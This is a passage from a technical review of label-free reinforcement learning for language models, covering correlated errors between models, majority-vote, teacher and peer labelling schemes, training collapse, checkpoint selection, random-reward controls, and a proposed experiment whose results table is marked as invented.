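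The twelve runs can't separate them either. The statistic compares each model with itself across the three settings, and every change of setting altered more than the agreement rate. A partner from another family also differs in skills and accuracy. The rewritten questions are about twice as long as the originals, so they may lower agreement partly by confusing the model that reads them. They also add variety to the training text. A cleaner experiment would compare partners like B and C above, whose labels are equally accurate but whose errors overlap with the policy's to different degrees.

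Goel and colleagues found some evidence on this in a different kind of training. They fine-tuned three larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on labels from four smaller ones (1 to 3 billion) across 15 language tasks. The smaller models had first been fine-tuned for each task. The more similar the two models were beforehand, the less the larger one gained, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the models. So the overlap in mistakes seems to matter on its own, but much less than one would infer from the raw correlation.

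Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the small model got right and a larger model fine-tuned on correct labels got wrong. The larger model trained on the small model's labels answered 42.2 percent of these correctly. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the small model, though some of it may be chance, since two training runs of one model can give different answers to borderline questions. They also say their results don't establish causation, because showing it would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse.

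### Whether stronger models err more alike

The largest survey of shared errors comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and asked how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
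|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They then estimated which factors make two models agree on errors more often. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. The rate was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5 points, while a shared company added 2.2.

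Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Question difficulty probably isn't the main cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. It may still contribute, since strong models get the easy questions right and the ones they still miss may be those with a tempting wrong answer.

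Newer results are mostly consistent with this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how correlated errors are among models that judge which of two responses is better. On the RewardBench test, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07. Pairing a strong model with a weak one could therefore make their errors less correlated, but the weak model's labels would also be wrong more often.

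*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. Over 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models averaged 0.90. However, the study measured how far answers strayed from a target, not whether models gave the same wrong answer, and one pair of top models is weak evidence for a general pattern. The trend in the larger surveys seems more reliable, though none of these studies shows that greater capability causes the overlap in errors.

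Pairwise figures can also understate how often all the models in a larger panel fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions and found an average pairwise error correlation of 0.46. Given that correlation, a standard statistical model predicts that all 15 will fail together on about 0.1 percent of the questions, or fewer than one, but they all failed on 16. The gap remained when the panel had only one model from each provider, so it is better to count joint failures directly when pooling votes from several models.

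A pool of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

### Hard cases, common ancestors and faulty questions

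Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

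Across a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. One such fault arose where programmers had to check whether three points lie on a line. If they do, the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot 180. Knight and Leveson argue that the specification wasn't to blame and suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.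 Knight and Leveson counted any two failures on the same input, whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so their count measures shared difficulty better than shared wrong answers.

Language models can also share errors because they learn from much of the same text. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that attributes similar behaviour across model families to shared pretraining data, similar alignment training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and reports that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

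Models with different brand names may also share an undisclosed ancestor, so the names are weak evidence of different origins. In the Helm data, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Different-sounding answers are also weak evidence that models make different errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 703 pairs of models. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was almost the same for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning (0.141) and furthest apart (0.139). But it fell from 0.167 to 0.086 as the models scored higher on a measure of how differently they seem to generate text. For a training run, it's safer to count shared wrong answers than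 to infer them from style.

Views sometimes share a wrong answer because the question is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same option. A very tempting mistake would produce this pattern, but so would an error in the answer key or an ambiguous question that all the models read the same way. Someone should read the questions behind a shared mistake before attributing it to the views. This takes a few minutes for a test set with 12 shared wrong answers.

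### Why the views grow alike during training

An agreement reward pays each model for matching the other, so their answers converge if training works as intended. As in the two-answer analysis, they may converge on the right answer or the wrong one. The earlier counts for the policy and B show why the agreement rate can't reveal which. They disagree on 25 questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose training makes them agree on all 25 and changes nothing else:

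| | Before training | Both adopt the right answers | Both adopt the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 57% | 82% | 82% |
| Policy's accuracy | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Same wrong answer | 12% | 12% | 37% |

Real runs should fall between the last two columns. In Co-RL, models from the same family quickly reached high agreement, while those from different families kept disagreeing on more questions. In a run that paired two vision-language models, agreement stayed well below 100 percent while the labels they exchanged became steadily more accurate. That pattern looks more like the middle column. But the published counts of shared wrong answers come only from before training, so it's unclear how much the overlap grew during training.

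Published curves can still give a minimum for how often two views share a wrong answer. Both views can't be right more often than the less accurate one is, so any agreement above that level must come from shared wrong answers. If two models agree on 82 percent of questions and the weaker one is right on 45 percent, they give the same wrong answer on at least 37 percent. The true share can be higher. For the policy and B before training, this calculation gives a minimum of only 2 percent, while the true share is 12 percent.

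## Choosing a scheme and judging its results

Counting the errors a candidate shares with the policy helps a team choose a partner, but the team can often narrow its options earlier by considering what it can prepare and how many models it can train. The table lists what each scheme adds, per question, to the policy's own rollouts in the published runs.

| Scheme | To prepare | Extra sampling | Extra models trained | What the label still depends on | Main failure |
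|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote | Nothing | None | None | The current policy | A popular wrong answer, then a constant one |
| Stored votes | One vote per question | None during training | None | The untrained policy | Labels never improve |
| Paraphrases | A faithful rewrite of every question | 8 rollouts on the rewrite | None | The current policy | Mistakes that survive rewording |
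| Moving teacher | An update schedule | 8 rollouts from the teacher | None | The policy's past versions | Slow drift |
| Peer model (Co-RL) | A model with different errors | 12 rollouts from the peer | One | The peer, which learns from the policy | Shared wrong answers |
| Pooled vote (RLCCF) | Several models | 48 rollouts from three others | Three | All the models, including the policy | One consistent but wrong model |
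| Cross-Model Entropy | A frozen verifier | None | None | What the verifier finds likely | Familiar wording beats correctness |
| Two roles (CoVerRL) | Checking prompts | Up to 16 checks, plus 6 revisions per rejection | None | The current policy | Misconceptions shared by solver and checker |
| Program check | A coding model and an interpreter | One program per voting rollout | None | The vote, and how the program reads the question | A misread question |
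| Formal proof (JURY-RL) | Lean and three 32B helper models | Up to 8 translations and 16 proof attempts | None | The translation into Lean | Unfaithful statements, missing proofs |

A second model takes up memory as well as adding compute for sampling. A teacher only has to generate text, and it can double as GRPO's reference model. A peer in training also needs its own gradients and optimiser state, which can take more memory than its weights.

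### Matching the scheme to the project

When a few hundred questions with known answers are available, majority voting with early stopping is a strong baseline that takes little compute. More complex schemes usually raise its peak score by only a few points. Storing the votes before training takes just as little compute and is much more stable, but the labels can't improve during training.

Without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy peaks during training, so stability matters more than the height of the peak. If only one model fits in memory, a slowly updated teacher is a sensible default, at least for runs of a few hundred steps. If two fit, a peer from another model family is more attractive, especially if its accuracy is similar and the project can use both models afterwards. Paraphrases seem most useful for word problems, and the DAPO-14k results suggest combining them with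 a teacher instead of using them alone.

The best scheme can also depend on the form of the questions. Programs suit problems where the calculation is the hard part, and a second role suits problems where substituting an answer back into the problem is easier than finding it. Formal proof needs mathematics that can be stated in Lean and a budget for large helper models. Cross-Model Entropy is the only scheme in the table designed for questions without a short answer, but it's a poor choice if factual accuracy matters more than fluent writing.

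Several published runs already used a much stronger model, for example to write the paraphrases. If such a model is available, it makes sense to first try using its answers to the training questions as labels. In the JURY-RL experiments, labels from a 72B model worked about as well as formal proofs for the two smaller policies.

### Where the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues reran the moving-teacher method of Zhang and colleagues as a baseline for Co-RL. These are averages over their seven benchmarks:

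| Policy | Majority vote | Moving teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 45.6 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.1 | 41.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.1 | 46.6 | +0.5 |

Training with the teacher gives lower scores than majority voting on the two smaller models and higher scores on the two larger ones. LiveCodeBench strongly affects the Qwen2.5-7B result. The teacher-trained model scores 15.4 on it, compared with 21.1 before training and 24.3 with majority voting. Without that benchmark, the teacher's lead over majority voting would grow from 0.9 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues saw no such drop with Qwen3-8B-Base, so the low score may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B or to how it formats code.

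On MATH500, the teacher beats majority voting with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in both studies, by 3.0 points in one and 3.2 in the other. With Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher is 0.8 points behind in the original study but 1.8 ahead in the rerun. The original used all the MATH training questions with 8 rollouts each, while the rerun used only the harder levels with 12. Either change could have contributed to the different result, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

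The evidence on peer labels is mixed too. Liu sampled eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K questions, kept up to two that matched a label, and fine-tuned the model on them. The labels came from the model's own majority vote, from the consensus of three peers (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B), or from the answer key. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points:

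| Model and test | Own vote | Peer consensus | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPQA | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH500, the peers' labels give about 80 percent of the gain that correct answers give at both model sizes, but they clearly beat the model's own vote only at 1.5B. The paper says that peer consensus matches or beats the model's own vote on every benchmark at 7B, but its table shows peer consensus slightly behind on MATH500 and GPQA.

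Liu suggests that a 7B model's own samples are already reliable enough to serve as labels. The peers' size may also matter. Two of them are 7B mathematics models, so they were much stronger labellers than the 1.5B model as well as different from it, and this experiment can't separate the benefit of strength from the benefit of difference.

Each row compares single runs, and the noise is probably large. At 7B, training on correct answers gave the smallest gain on GSM8K, even though the training questions came from it. The test sets also seem to have been small. The 7B model's starting score on MATH500 is given as 0.505, which isn't possible with 500 questions, and all the changes are multiples of half a point. Both facts are consistent with a 200-question test, where each question is worth half a point. Because the labels were fixed before fine-tuning, the experiment provides little evidence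 about collapse in reinforcement learning.

None of the labels changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not even the correct ones. The model already scored 76 percent on MATH500, and you can't tell which labels are better from a model with so little room to improve.

### Best checkpoints hide collapse

For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, Zhang and colleagues' main table lists the MATH500 scores that the majority-vote, entropy and self-certainty models had before they collapsed to 2.8. The moving teacher, at 77.8, therefore appears only 1.2 points better than rewarding low entropy.

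The results of Yang and colleagues raise the same problem. In their main table, Qwen2.5-7B averages 56.7 when trained with the entropy reward, higher than with majority voting or the moving teacher. But their training curves show that this reward makes responses grow until they reach the length limit, after which accuracy collapses.

Reporting the best checkpoint favors the baselines, but it usefully shows how good a scheme can be if someone stops training at the right moment. Finding that moment requires known answers, which these methods are supposed to do without. A study therefore also needs to report the final score, which shows how a scheme performs when nobody is checking accuracy during training.

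Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has independent noise of one point. The highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Picking checkpoints this way raises the reported score more for a scheme whose accuracy fluctuates than for a steady one.

A separate validation set lets researchers choose checkpoints without using the test, provided that it contains no test questions. Zhang and colleagues monitored training with the entire MATH test split of 5,000 questions, which includes the 500 questions of MATH500. If they used the results to choose checkpoints, the choice depended partly on test questions.

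### Two models and twice the budget

Co-RL trains two models, so comparing it with one model trained on its own vote is unequal. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained both models of each pair separately with majority voting. At test time, every prediction was a vote over eight rollouts, either all from one model or four from each. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and AMC:

| Tested model | Trained separately | Trained with Co-RL |
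|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both, voting together | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both, voting together | 69.7 | 72.3 |

The Co-RL ensembles lead by 2.0 to 3.1 points across these two pairs and a pair of vision-language models trained on two data sets. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't come just from having two trained models.

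In the individual rows, Qwen2.5-3B gains only 0.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gains 10.1, mostly because its separately trained version scores just 65.7 on GSM8K with a vote over eight answers. In the main results, the same model with the same kind of training scored 77.9 with a single answer per question. Voting should normally raise the score, so the two figures probably come from different checkpoints or test settings. On MATH500 and AMC, Llama gains 2.8 and 6.0 points.

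For someone who only wants a better Qwen model, the budgets still aren't equal, because half of Co-RL's training goes to Llama. A fair comparison would use a single Qwen run with twice the resources. In the closest published test, RLCCF compared training a pool of models together with training them separately on equally large votes, and the pool added 0.9 points on average.

Averages over benchmarks can also give a few questions too much weight. AMC has 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points of its score, and near 45 percent accuracy the sampling error is more than 5 points. In the table above, the larger Co-RL ensemble beats the separately trained one by five questions on AMC, two on MATH500, and about 1.1 points on GSM8K. The five AMC questions account for 2.0 points of its average lead of about 2.5, because each counts as much in that average as 16 GSM8K questions.

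### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Even a large, repeatable gain over the untrained model may not come from the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with ground-truth rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

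This is surprising because a random reward gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero, so it shouldn't shift the policy on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which can bias updates toward behavior the model already favors, here reasoning in the style of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

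Contamination is a rival explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, can reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The survey leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

A replication in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) included a reward for matching *wrong* majority answers. This reward too noticeably raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. The replication also found that the official chat template substantially lowers the scores of untrained Qwen base models, so part of an apparent gain may come from the model getting used to the prompt.

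Switching to Llama isn't a complete safeguard. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the string, and the paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It attributes this to the instruction prompting useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

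Given these results, experiments need a control run whose rewards carry no information about the answers. One simple way to do this is to compute the agreement rewards as usual and then shuffle them among the rollouts for the same question. If five of eight rollouts matched the label, five rollouts chosen at random get the reward. This keeps the number of rewards and the size of the advantages the same but removes their link to the answers. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include a random-reward run in their main comparisons.

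Such a control matters most on tests where almost any training helps. Training on MATH raised Qwen3-8B-Base's GSM8K score from 27.8 to 87.2 with the entropy reward, which is computed without using any answers, and to 87.3 with a reward based on the answer key.

### A plan for a fair test

Suppose a team wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is worth training as a peer for Qwen2.5-7B. DAPO-14k is a good training set for this because majority voting has collapsed on it before. Each step uses 128 questions, and all runs have the same prompts, learning rate and KL coefficient.

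| Run | Rollouts Qwen learns from | Further rollouts for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Own vote | 16 | 16 from Qwen |
| Own vote, double budget | 32 | 32 from Qwen |
| Own vote, shuffled rewards | 16 | 16 from Qwen |
| Stored votes | 16 | 32 from untrained Qwen, once |
| Moving teacher | 16 | 16 from the teacher |
| Peer | 16 | 16 from Llama, which also trains on them |
| Answer key | 16 | None |

The double-budget run uses roughly as much compute as training the pair. If the team wants to keep both models, it should also train Llama separately on its own vote. It should report GPU hours too, since rollouts differ in length.

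Every run lasts 600 steps, or between five and six passes through the data. The majority-vote runs of Zhang and colleagues failed on this data set after half as many steps. The teacher keeps a constant averaging weight, because freezing the teacher near the end would hide late drift.

Every 50 steps, the team measures accuracy on 200 questions with known answers, kept out of both training and testing. It uses these measurements to choose the best checkpoint and to identify collapse, defined, for example, as accuracy at least 10 points below its earlier peak at two measurements in a row. The final tests should include MATH500, for comparison with other papers, and a competition newer than either model. The untrained model should be tested with whichever prompt format works best for it.

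The number of seeds determines how small a gap between schemes the test can detect. If runs of the same scheme differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap must be at least about 3.4 points to be significant at the usual 95 percent level with three seeds per scheme, or about 1.4 points with ten. Most gains over majority voting in this field are between one and four points, and many come from single runs.

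Judging stability also requires repeated runs. If three out of three runs avoid collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63 percent. With ten out of ten, it could be as high as 26 percent.

Here are invented MATH500 results, averaged over three seeds:

| Run | Final score | Best checkpoint | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0 | 58.0 | – |
| Own vote, shuffled rewards | 65.0 | 66.0 | 0 of 3 |
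| Own vote | 5.0 | 74.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Own vote, double budget | 7.0 | 75.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Stored votes | 73.5 | 74.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Moving teacher | 74.5 | 75.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Peer | 76.0 | 76.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Answer key | 78.5 | 79.0 | 0 of 3 |

The peer run's best checkpoint scores 18.5 points above the untrained model. Shuffled rewards produce 8 of those points, so only about 10 depend on the content of the labels. The peer run leads the double-budget run by 1.5 points, which is too small a difference to confirm with three seeds.

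The difference in stability is much clearer. All six runs with Qwen's own unshuffled vote collapsed, and none of the three peer runs did. If the peer made no difference, that split would occur about 1 time in 84. But stored votes were also stable and used a fraction of the resources, and the peer's 2.5-point lead over them is also within the noise. On these results, the team should avoid long runs on Qwen's own vote, and it would need more seeds to justify using a peer.
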